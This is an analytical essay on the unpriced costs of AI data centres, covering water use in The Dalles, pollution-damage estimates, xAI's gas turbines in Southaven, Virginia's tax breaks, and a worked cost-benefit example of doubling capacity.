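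This is a good answer to the fear that AI will use up the country's water, but it doesn't help a particular town. The City of Hillsboro, also in Oregon, estimates that data centres used 1.76% of its water in 2025. The share in The Dalles was more than 20 times as high. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas already under high water stress. If a company's extra water comes from a river, no seller represents the interests of the fish.

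Annual totals also don't show seasonal peaks. Evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when streams are low and people water their gardens. A city has to build enough pumps and pipes to meet demand on those days. Google used an average of 1.5 million gallons a day in The Dalles in 2025. If its peak use was twice that, the city needed 3 million gallons a day of capacity for Google, out of about 10 million available before the new works.

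### Disclosure rules and replenishment

Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their water use every year, but it publishes only combined totals. California's governor vetoed a reporting bill in October 2025. Ahmed writes that Oregon has almost no reporting requirements, though a state advisory committee asked the Oregon Water Policy and Innovation Service (2026) to research options. The Water Foundation wants companies to report peak demand as well as annual use. Peak figures would be more useful to a city deciding how large a pump to buy.

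Companies often respond to concerns about water by promising to put back more than they use. *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities* (Koley and Townsend, 2026) sets out Google's promise. The company says it replenished more than 7 billion gallons in 2025 and that its 165 projects in 97 watersheds will restore over 19 billion gallons a year by 2030, more than twice what it consumed in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). These volumes are estimates of how much less water there would have been without the projects.

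The goal is an average across all offices and data centres (Google, 2026). The Dalles accounts for only a few per cent of the company's consumption, so Google could meet the goal without returning any water there. Repairing a leak in Nebraska, for example, adds no water to the Dog River. Google has also paid for tree planting and a rebuilt canal in Oregon. Those projects help The Dalles only if they leave more water in the streams and aquifer that the city uses, and they help the salmon only if some of that extra water is there in late summer.

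## Pollution from the electricity that data centres use

Coal and gas power stations release fine particles, gases that form more particles downwind, and carbon dioxide. The particles shorten the lives of people who breathe them, and the carbon dioxide warms the climate. The price of electricity usually includes little of the cost of this harm.

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates the gross external damages of about 2,800 American data centres at $24.6 billion in 2025. It applies the approach that Nicholas Muller and two other economists used in their 2011 damage accounts for American industry.

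### How Muller gets from kilowatts to dollars

1. Muller takes each facility's power from a commercial database and converts it to yearly electricity use: megawatt-hours = kilowatts ÷ 1,000 × overhead × 8,760 hours × load factor. The overhead covers cooling and other equipment. The load factor is the share of capacity in use, which he sets at 55%.
2. He assigns each facility the average emissions of its region of the grid: emissions = megawatt-hours × (regional emissions ÷ regional generation). The generation includes nuclear, wind and solar plants, which emit nothing while they run.
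3. A computer model called AP4 estimates how much those emissions add to fine particles in every county.
4. The model turns the added particles into deaths, separately for each age group: deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × added particles)). The number β measures how strongly the death rate rises with pollution, and comes from a long-running study of American adults.
5. He values each death at $10 million and each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190, and adds up the results.

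Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has a million people and 10,000 deaths in a normal year. Data centres add 0.02 micrograms of particles to each cubic metre of its air, and β is 0.006. The formula gives 1.2 extra deaths a year, valued at $12 million. People in the county wouldn't notice such a small change, but similar changes could add up across the roughly 3,000 US counties.

The $10 million figure scales up what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate the figure from surveys and from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Muller uses the same value for everyone in the US, rich or poor, so the estimate avoids the problem that gave an injury in Nairobi a low value.

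### Virginia's share of the damage

Virginia has the largest total. In this table, the capacity, carbon dioxide and deaths come from dividing Muller's published totals by his assumptions.

| | Virginia's data centres, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capacity, including cooling | About 9,600 megawatts |
| Electricity used | 46.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) |
| Carbon dioxide | About 18 million tons |
| Climate damage, at $190 a ton | $3.42 billion |
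| Deaths from fine particles | About 87 |
| Air-pollution damage, at $10 million a death | $0.87 billion |
| Total damage | $4.29 billion |
| Damage per megawatt-hour | $92 |

Many of those deaths happen outside Virginia, because Muller assigns damage to the state where the data centre is.

Commercial customers in Virginia pay about $95 per megawatt-hour, so a tax equal to the pollution damage would nearly double the price. In six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage per megawatt-hour is higher than the price.

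At the national average of $98 in pollution damage per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt AI data centre running all year would cause about $860 million in damage. A tax of that size would nearly double the site's running costs but would be small compared with the cost of building it. The tax probably wouldn't stop a frontier developer, but it would be a strong reason to buy cleaner power.

### National results

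Muller estimates that American data centres used about 250 TWh in 2025, or 5–6% of the country's electricity. Generating that electricity caused an estimated $20 billion of damage from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution. The air pollution figure implies about 460 deaths. Texas and Virginia together account for 30% of the total damage.

Muller's range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time:

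| Assumption changed | Total damage |
|---|---|
| None | $24.6 billion |
| Carbon at $50 a ton | $9.9 billion |
| Stronger link between particles and deaths | $30.7 billion |
| Load factor of 75% | $33.6 billion |

The assumptions could also be wrong together. A higher load factor combined with the stronger link to deaths would give about $42 billion.

The total includes ordinary computing and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI. In Muller's breakdown by type of facility, 121 cryptocurrency mines account for $5.15 billion, or about 21% of the total, although the paper's text rounds this up to a quarter.

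The damage equals about 5% of the output (GDP) of the data processing and hosting industry. In North Dakota it is 5.5 times the industry's output in the state, $665 million against $121 million, and in Wyoming it is about twice the output. These state ratios may be misleading, because the output figures are for 2024, a year earlier than the damage, and seem to depend on where companies record their income. California has 37% of the industry's output but causes only 2% of the damage, presumably because many companies run their business there and their machines elsewhere. North Dakota's ratio shows that the state gets little measured income from hosting the machines, not that the computing is worth less than the harm.

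### The comparison with AI's benefits

Muller puts AI's share at 15%, a figure from a 2025 report that he attributes to the International Energy Agency. That share comes to 38 TWh of electricity and $3.7 billion in damage. The damage is 2.4% of the gain if AI raises American GDP by 0.5%, or roughly $154 billion a year, and about 12% if AI raises it by only 0.1%.

The 15% is probably out of date. By the Berkeley researchers' figures, AI used 23% of American data-centre electricity in 2023, and they expected it to use more than half by 2028, so 40% seems a fair guess for now. Muller also estimates that planned facilities would use another 210 TWh and cause $20.8 billion in damage a year. The table includes these changes, on the assumption that every planned facility is for AI.

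| | AI's damage per year | Share of a 0.5% gain | Share of a 0.1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is 15% of current use (Muller) | $3.7 billion | 2.4% | 12% |
| AI is 40% of current use | $9.8 billion | 6% | 32% |
| 15%, plus all planned facilities | $24.5 billion | 16% | 80% |
| 40%, plus all planned facilities | $30.6 billion | 20% | 99% |
| The same, with carbon at $50 a ton | $12.3 billion | 8% | 40% |

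Muller's conclusion still holds if AI adds 0.5% to GDP, but by a much smaller margin. If AI adds 0.1%, the damage could cancel nearly the whole gain. The rows with planned facilities are a severe test because developers may never build some of these facilities, others will do ordinary computing, and those that run AI should add to output as well as pollution.

GDP also overstates the benefit to be weighed against the harm, because part of any extra output goes to replacing worn-out chips.

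AI companies, their customers and their shareholders receive most of the gain, while the climate damage falls on people around the world, many of them not yet born. Host communities receive taxes, often a lot, but *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026) cites an analysis by the research group Good Jobs First, which found that at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year through tax breaks for data centres. A gain forty times as large as the damage could compensate everyone harmed, but at present nobody has to pay them.

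### The value of a ton of carbon

The carbon value affects the estimate more than anything else. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so economists add up the future harm from one more ton and discount it to today's money. Both of Muller's values come from the Biden administration. The later one, $190 a ton, uses a discount rate of about 2% a year, and the earlier one, about $50, uses 3%. At 2%, $1,000 of harm in a hundred years counts as $138 today, and at 3% it counts as $52. The later value also uses newer research on the damage from warming.

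In 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using such values wherever the law allowed. If carbon dioxide is valued at zero, Muller's total falls to the $4.6 billion for air pollution. That is hard to defend as an estimate of harm, because it assumes that carbon dioxide does no damage. People who accept that warming does harm can still disagree about the discount rate, which is partly a moral question about how much future people should count.

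### Average and marginal emissions

In the second step, Muller assigns data centres the average emissions of their region. The relevant measure for deciding whether to build another data centre is marginal emissions, meaning those from the plants that run more because of it. Nuclear reactors and wind farms already produce all they can, so the extra power usually comes from gas or coal.

Suppose a region gets half its power from nuclear plants and half from gas plants that emit 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The average rate is 0.2 tons, but if gas meets all the new demand, the marginal rate is 0.4, and Muller's method would underestimate the damage by half. In a region that is half coal and half gas, the method could overestimate the damage, because the average includes coal plants that would have run anyway.

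Muller's national figures imply about 0.42 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. An efficient gas plant emits around 0.4 tons and a coal plant around 1. Estimated emissions would barely change if efficient gas plants met the demand, and would more than double if coal plants did. Over several years, emissions also depend on what utilities build for data centres and which old plants they keep open.

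Some evidence suggests that the average understates deaths. *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) reports on an MIT study that modelled how demand from data centres moves through the interconnected grid. The study attributed 5.3% of electricity-related deaths in 2023 to data centres, which accounted for 3.8% of generation, so their electricity was about 40% deadlier than average. Some of this difference could arise because data centres are in dirtier regions, which Muller's regional rates already reflect.

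The study also found some of the highest death rates in Nebraska and Iowa, and elevated rates in Kansas, South Dakota, Missouri and Arkansas, which have relatively few data centres. Virginia's counties collect property taxes from their data centres, and people in those states breathe some of the pollution.

### How "The Unpaid Toll" compares

Muller's work follows an earlier estimate, which became widely known as *The Unpaid Toll* and has since been revised and renamed *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The current version uses the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) COBRA model, which does much the same job as AP4. The paper also assigns data centres the average emissions of their region, but it leaves out carbon and includes asthma, heart attacks and other illness as well as deaths.

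| | Han and colleagues | MIT study | Muller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Electricity used | 176 TWh | 3.8% of US generation | About 250 TWh |
| Deaths | 433 | 650, including 137 from ozone | About 460 |
| Air-pollution damage | $6.7 billion | – | $4.6 billion |
| Climate damage | Left out | – | $20 billion |

Han and colleagues estimate more air-pollution damage than Muller does, from much less electricity. For grid power alone, their figures come to about $35 of damage per megawatt-hour, compared with $18 for his. They find about a quarter more deaths per unit of electricity, possibly because COBRA's emissions data start from 2016 and don't account for rules made after May 2018. Their damage per death, which includes the cost of illness, is also about 50% higher. The gap is no larger than the uncertainty in either estimate, since Muller's own estimate per megawatt-hour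 rises above theirs when he assumes a stronger link between particles and deaths.

Han and colleagues also include the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts and have to test regularly. They assume these emit 10% of what their permits allow, which adds $0.5 billion in damage nationally. Virginia's generators emitted about 7% of the permitted amount in 2023. In a long blackout they could reach the limit, and Virginia's generators alone would then cause $2.2 billion to $3 billion in damage.

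For 2028, Han and colleagues project damage of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion, with up to 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. The higher figure is 3.5% of the harm from all American power plants, furnaces and other stationary sources that burn fuel. The average household's share of the 2023 damage was $47, but in the worst-affected county it was about seven times that. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply Virginia's data centres.

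The paper also tests moving computing to places and times where generating electricity does less harm to health. The researchers simulated this for one technology company's 13 American sites, assuming that each could use up to one and a half times its normal power. Estimated health damage fell by about a quarter, from $393 million to $292 million a year, and the electricity bill fell by 3%. Minimising carbon emissions alone made health damage slightly worse, because a grid with low carbon emissions may still have its dirtiest plant upwind of a city. AI training suits this approach fairly well because nobody needs the results immediately. But a company whose chips are already busy at every site has no spare capacity to move the work to.

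### xAI's turbines in Southaven

All three national estimates concentrate on electricity from the grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, instead used gas turbines to power Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where it trains its chatbot Grok. It installed them just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, because the grid could not deliver enough power in time, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. By July 2026 there were 69 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Neighbours describe a constant drone, like a plane taking off.

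A plant that size normally needs an air permit before construction. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The regulator approved permits for permanent turbines at the site in March 2026. In July the company agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). In August it said it had shut down 11 of them.

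Muller's method would assign Colossus 2 the average emissions of its grid region. We can estimate the error using *Behind-the-Meter Versus Grid Electricity for AI Datacenters* (Dominici, 2026), which models deaths from fine particles for Colossus 2 and for Colossus 1, an older xAI site 12 kilometres away that runs on grid power.

| | Deaths a year at 240 megawatts | Where most of them occur |
|---|---|---|
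| Grid power (Colossus 1) | 10.8 | 94% at least 250 km away |
| On-site gas (Colossus 2) | 3.7 | 82% within 50 km |
| Muller's average for Tennessee | About 7 | Spread across many states |

The last row applies Muller's air-pollution damage per megawatt-hour in Tennessee to 240 megawatts running all year. Using the grid average for on-site gas gives about twice as many deaths as Dominici estimates, and places most of them in the wrong locations. Colossus 2 is also much larger than 240 megawatts. At the capacity the state has permitted, Dominici estimates 11.4 deaths a year, with people in low-income areas with many residents of colour bearing the largest share.

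At Muller's $10 million a death, that is about $114 million a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents opponents of the plant, published a lower estimate of $30 million to $44 million for 41 permanent turbines. Neither figure covers the temporary turbines, which may well be dirtier.

### What satellites have measured

Modelled estimates of deaths depend on assumptions about what the stacks emit. Two studies in 2026 used satellite instruments to look for the pollution directly. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the US hourly, to detect the plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) used two satellites and found that nitrogen dioxide over the area rose by about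 half as the turbine fleet grew. That was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the US since 2020.

About 116,000 people live in the hotspot. Most are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. A satellite measures all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and space, so the concentration people breathe may have risen by more or less than half. The hotspot has no regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor to measure that change directly.

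xAI says that the state approved the turbines in writing, that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and modelling show no violations, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Fifth Circuit the Military Relies on Grok for Targeting* (2026). Even if all of this is true, people may still be getting ill. The EPA treats fine particles as harmful even below the legal limit, and most of the deaths in these models come from air that meets the standard.

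Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, defends the project by citing its $20 billion investment and thousands of jobs, and says it will keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, according to DeSoto County News. His point about rates is fair, and PJM's market monitor wants data centres to arrange their own generation for the same reason. But if the new supply comes from gas turbines near houses, the neighbours breathe the pollution while other people save on their bills. The jobs are less certain, since *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that the whole development is expected to create 100.

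Other developers also plan to power data centres directly with gas. The planned capacity for this in America nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment would pollute more per unit of electricity than the efficient gas plants utilities usually build. Estimates of data centres' pollution that rely on grid averages will become less accurate as these projects open.

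### The lawsuit against xAI

In April 2026 the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act for running 27 turbines without permits. Its lawyers at Earthjustice say the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run. In May the NAACP asked the court to shut the plant down until it has permits and pollution controls.

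The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military relies on Grok to choose targets, and that Grok would effectively stop working if the NAACP got the order it sought. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026).

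On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found that the turbines do not qualify as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. Neither ruling decided whether xAI must pay or switch anything off.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or at least $27 million a day for a one-gigawatt site. A company could therefore decide it was worth running the turbines first and arguing about the permit later. Any penalties would go mostly to the US Treasury, so people in Southaven and Memphis would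 gain much more from pollution controls than from the fine.

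## Cost-benefit cases for scaling with the omitted costs added

A company deciding whether to build a data centre weighs its own revenue and costs, while a government is supposed to consider the effects on everyone. Few governments have examined the industry as closely as Virginia's. In 2023 the legislature's audit commission (JLARC) told its staff to study the industry's effects on jobs, tax revenue, power, water and neighbours.

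### Jobs and output in Virginia

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) draws on more than 250 interviews and commissioned models of the state's economy and power grid. It estimates that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year and added $9.1 billion to Virginia's output, each just over 1% of the state total. Construction accounted for four-fifths of the jobs. A large building needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it is running, so most of the benefit lasts only as long as companies keep building.

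These figures measure activity rather than benefit. They include the full wage of an experienced electrician who earns $116,000 a year wiring data centres, although a hospital might have paid her nearly as much. A cost-benefit analysis would count only the difference between the two wages, or most of her wage if she would otherwise have been out of work. Few electricians seem to have been out of work, since a union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that its training courses had grown from 300 apprentices to 500 to meet demand.

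JLARC did examine the burdens, and found that unconstrained demand for power in the state would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. The centres were paying their full share of utilities' costs at the time, but growth in demand could still add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Most sites used no more water than a large office building. Their backup generators produced less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions.

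But JLARC never subtracts any of this from the $9.1 billion. In a note beside the estimate, it acknowledges that its model leaves out some costs, such as harm to health and the environment from higher carbon emissions. Muller puts the pollution damage from Virginia's data centres in 2025 at $4.29 billion, nearly half of JLARC's output figure, though the industry had grown a lot by then. Most of that damage falls on people outside Virginia, which helps explain why a state auditor might leave it out.

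### What the sales-tax exemption returns

Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators. According to JLARC, this saved companies $929 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Companies reported that the saving had reached $1.94 billion by 2025 (Virginia Department of Taxation, *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report*, 2026).

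Estimates of the public return on Virginia's data center sales tax break vary widely. In 2024, JLARC estimated that the state recovered 48 cents in revenue per dollar of forgone tax. In November 2026 it lowered the estimate to 22 cents (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). It also lowered its estimate of jobs per $1 million of forgone tax from 84 in 2024 to 29 (Scott, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*, 2026). The Department of Taxation, however, calculates a return of about $1.65 per dollar.

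Much of the disagreement is about whose revenue to count. Two-thirds of the revenue in the department's estimate goes to cities and counties, and JLARC's figures exclude that share. According to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026), Loudoun County alone expects $1.3 billion from data centres this year, and such income has already helped it cut property tax rates. A resident of a Virginia county without data centres shares the state's loss but gets none of this local revenue.

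The return also depends on how much investment would have come anyway. The department assumes 10%, based on a 2019 JLARC review. A Georgia review found that 70% of data-centre construction there would have happened without the state's tax break, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. The table applies both shares to the department's revenue estimates, which count five years of taxes on the investment made in each of two years.

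| | State and local revenue |
|---|---|
| With the exemption | $5.3 billion |
| Without it, if 10% of the investment had come anyway | $0.9 billion |
| Without it, if 70% had come anyway | $6.0 billion |

The last two rows include sales tax on the equipment that companies would have bought even without the exemption. The exemption raises revenue only if less than about 62% of the investment would have come without it.

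Nationally, the share of projects that would have gone ahead anyway must be much higher, because a company that skips Virginia will usually build in another state. At least 38 states offer such incentives, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). In Washington's urban counties, companies saved $42.4 million and reported 53 permanent jobs at family wages, or $800,000 per permanent job. There were also nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. Each state may have good reason to match its neighbours' offers, even if all states would be better off without any incentives.

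A tax break is a transfer from taxpayers to companies. It can return more than a dollar for each dollar of tax forgone even if the project does more harm than good, and less than a dollar even if the project is well worth having.

### What users would want to be paid to give up AI

Output figures also miss benefits, because a free chatbot adds little to GDP however useful it is. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson measure such benefits with a choice experiment. They ask people whether they would give up a product for a month in return for a stated sum, and vary the sum from person to person. The share who accept each sum shows how much people value the product.

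*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) arrives at roughly $97 billion for 2024 by multiplying its average of $98 a month for generative AI by about 82 million American users and 12 months.

The method surveys only users, so it captures benefits they don't pay for but omits costs the industry doesn't pay for, such as a labeller's nightmares or the harm to a family living beside the turbines. Researchers could use the same method to measure these costs, for example by offering households in Southaven a choice between living with the turbines for another month and paying a stated sum to have them switched off. Until someone does this, setting the $97 billion against the industry's private costs compares a broad measure of benefits with a narrow measure of costs.

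The answers may also overstate what users gain as a group. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Some people may value an AI assistant partly because their colleagues or classmates have one. This effect is probably weaker for AI, since a chatbot is useful even if nobody else has it.

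A bigger problem for decisions about scaling is that $98 is the value of having generative AI at all. Someone deciding whether to double computing capacity needs to know how much more people would value better models, which the survey didn't measure.

### Two attempts to list the costs together

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give one of the broadest lists of AI's external costs: electricity and water use, lost jobs, emissions and electronic waste, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, and catastrophic risk. For each, they explain who bears the cost and why it is hard to measure. For instance, utilities meter a data centre's electricity, but the meter can't show how much went to AI.

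The list omits data labellers and gives no money values. It also mixes real costs with transfers. It counts higher electricity prices as an external cost, although much of the increase goes to the owners of existing power plants. It also counts lost payroll tax, which is money the government doesn't receive rather than a resource AI uses up.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer costs but measures more of those it covers. "Hyper-datafication" is the paper's term for producing data on an industrial scale to build AI. It includes collecting existing data, generating synthetic data, and recording things only so that models can train on them. One dataset recorded for training contains 3,670 hours of video that 923 people filmed from their own point of view.

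Wilson and colleagues examined about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Storing the datasets there had used about 1 gigawatt-hour of electricity, and storing copies on users' machines had used more than 2 terawatt-hours, assuming one download in ten stays on a disk for three months. Generating that much electricity would emit about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would do $195 million of damage at Muller's carbon value. They consider their estimate a lower bound, but a disk already running needs hardly any extra power to hold one more file, so the added cost could be much smaller.

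They also surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers. Sixty said they saw graphic content every day, and pay showed no consistent relationship with exposure. If wages compensated for the risk, workers who saw more of this material should have earned more. The sample came from a workers' collective and the pay bands were wide, so the survey could have missed a small bonus like the one Sama paid. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the market already compensates workers for such injuries.

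The study leaves out water, minerals, electronic waste and emissions from making hardware. It puts no money value on the harm to workers.

### A decision to double capacity

To decide whether to expand, we need the costs and benefits that the expansion would add:

net benefit = added benefits − private costs − added external costs

Suppose a developer has a one-gigawatt data centre and is considering building another to train a larger model and serve more customers. Epoch AI estimated that a site of that size would cost $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the construction cost is $7.6 billion a year. Adding the running cost and an invented figure of $1.5 billion a year for staff, paid data work and interest brings the total to $10 billion a year.

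Suppose customers would pay $10.5 billion a year for the extra service, towards the low end of the estimate Gaffney cites of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. For now, this is the only benefit counted.

The external costs use figures from the earlier cases:

- Pollution costs $860 million a year at Muller's national average, or about $350 million if a ton of carbon dioxide costs $50 instead of $190.
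- Cooling evaporates up to 10,700 acre-feet of water. Its scarcity value is about $2 million at the average for irrigation and $30 million at the highest estimate.
- The new model requires 1,000 more people to read violent material, and 400 of them become ill. Both numbers are invented. The harm is $5 million if a healthy year is worth an average Kenyan income, and $110 million at the value American health economists often use.

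| Millions of dollars a year | Developer's own view | Low external costs | High external costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added benefits | 10,500 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Private costs | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Pollution | – | −350 | −860 |
| Water scarcity | – | −2 | −30 |
| Injury to data workers | – | −5 | −110 |
| Writing the existing text | – | 0 | 0 |
| Transfers | – | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 500 | About 140 | −500 |

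Text that people have already written adds no cost to the analysis, whether replacing it would cost $24 billion or $9 trillion. The developer's private costs include what it pays specialists for new writing. If better models lead people to post fewer answers in public, that loss is an external cost, but there is no good estimate of it.

Transfers can be large, but they add up to zero. If the new site raises electricity capacity payments by $500 million, that amount moves from households to power plant owners. A sales-tax exemption on $30 billion of equipment would, at Virginia's rates, save the developer about $350 million a year over five years and cost taxpayers the same amount. The exemption could still decide whether the site gets built, because without it the developer's $500 million surplus would shrink to $150 million.

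Pollution and injury do enter the total. In this example, they turn a net gain into a net loss only if benefits exceed private costs by less than $1 billion, or 10% of private costs. If customers would pay $12 billion, the project still produces a net gain of $1 billion after all external costs. So the omitted costs matter most for projects that are only just profitable.

The developer could also build the project with clean power. Without the pollution, external costs in the high case come to $140 million, which leaves $360 million of the surplus. The project would therefore still be worthwhile if clean power cost up to $41 more per megawatt-hour.

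An assessment made after construction will nearly always favour keeping the site open. By then the developer has spent the $38 billion and could recover little of it by closing the site, while customers' payments easily cover the running and external costs together.

The table leaves out the higher risk of blackouts, and including it would lower the result. The table also counts all $10.5 billion as new value, although some of it may come from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival for much the same service.

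### Mistakes that a positive total can hide

A project can pass this test and still be in the wrong place. Suppose one site's electricity is $5 per megawatt-hour cheaper than another's but causes $50 more pollution damage per megawatt-hour. A developer that draws one gigawatt all year saves $44 million by choosing the cheaper site and adds $438 million of harm. The same calculation applies to the choice of technology, since a gas turbine looks better than a battery if the buyer pays nothing for the harm its exhaust causes.

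The total also doesn't show who is harmed. It combines gains in Loudoun County with harm from coal smoke in West Virginia, and a positive result does not reduce that harm.

Companies also tend to waste whatever they don't pay for. Chips are expensive, so developers work hard to keep them in use. Labelling platforms have little reason to cut workers' unpaid waiting time, and Google pays no more for water in The Dalles when the river is low. Some of this waste would cost little to prevent, so the harm can be unnecessary even when the project is worth having.

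### Benefits that developers aren't paid for

AI also produces benefits that developers don't get paid for, and these may be much larger than the costs. The $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated is 10 times the pollution damage from AI if AI accounts for 40% of current data-centre use, and 26 times if it accounts for 15%, the two shares considered earlier. Their estimate doesn't include scientific results. Researchers have free access to more than 200 million predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and a drug that comes from one of them could help people who have never used AI.

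In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus, who also co-wrote the 2011 pollution accounts, estimated that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is at all similar, companies may be building too little of it, and adding only the unpaid costs to the calculation would make that shortfall worse.

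This justifies including unpaid benefits, but not leaving pollution unpriced. In the worked example, another $1 billion of unpaid benefits would more than restore a positive result. Pigou's approach would be to subsidise the discovery and tax the pollution, because a protein prediction is just as useful if the computer that made it ran on clean power. Much of AI's benefit also comes from models that already exist, and the next gigawatt may add more or less benefit than the last.

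A net gain also doesn't compensate the people who lose. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed judging a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Cost-benefit analysis generally uses this test, which doesn't require the winners to pay. Many of the losers also benefit. A family near the turbines in Southaven may use a free chatbot, and if their losses are small they could be better off overall. But a Kenyan worker with severe trauma, or someone who dies early from breathing fine particles, loses far more than a chatbot could be worth to them.

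### Taxes, payments and lawsuits

A tax works best for pollution, which harms many people a little and increases with every hour the machines run. The rate has to match the added harm for the tax to work as Pigou intended.

In June 2026 Virginia lawmakers approved a tax of this general kind, the first American tax on data centres' electricity, but kept the sales-tax exemption that the state Senate had wanted to repeal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The tax covers electricity that data centres generate themselves as well as what they buy, so a company can't avoid it by installing its own turbines.

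The tax comes to $11 per megawatt-hour, about an eighth of the $92 in pollution damage that Muller's figures imply for Virginia. The rate is the same for coal and solar power, so it encourages companies to use less electricity but not to choose a cleaner source. The state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, in proportion to what each company paid. Data centres would reach that limit at about 55 terawatt-hours, less than a fifth above their 2025 use, and the industry as a whole would pay no additional tax on further growth. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia legislature approves tax on data center electricity consumption* concludes from the refund that the state wanted to balance its budget rather than discourage data centres. Even at the limit, the tax would recover less than a third of what the exemption saved companies in 2025.

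Faivre and Cen compare several other possible taxes. A tax on each token that a customer buys would miss most of the computing used in training. A tax on renting computing power would reach training but give large developers a reason to own their data centres. A tax on the electricity and water a data centre uses would cover both training and customer use, whoever owns the data centre, and could rely on existing meters, but it would also fall on other services such as email and video. Any of these taxes may drive companies to places with lower taxes.

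Wilson and colleagues propose a corporate tax on data, to discourage hoarding and compensate the people who produce and label it. This seems less well targeted, because it would tax a terabyte of weather records as much as a terabyte of violent video, even though only the video could traumatise the person who labels it.

Some proposals would mainly redistribute money. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. This could spread AI's profits more widely, but a one-time charge gives a company no reason to run a cleaner power station afterwards. Revenue from any AI tax also doesn't automatically reach the people harmed. Faivre and Cen note that a law would have to reserve it for them.

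Direct payment can reach the people who bear the omitted costs, if someone can identify them. It suits writers of new text and data workers, whose clients could pay for waiting time and counselling. How the payment works matters as much as its size. Google's $28.5 million for waterworks in The Dalles was a fixed sum, so unlike a seasonal charge, it gives the company no reason to use less water in a dry August. Faivre and Cen describe a similar problem with tax credits for companies that pay creators. A credit based on the total paid would encourage a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of people paid would encourage many tiny payments.

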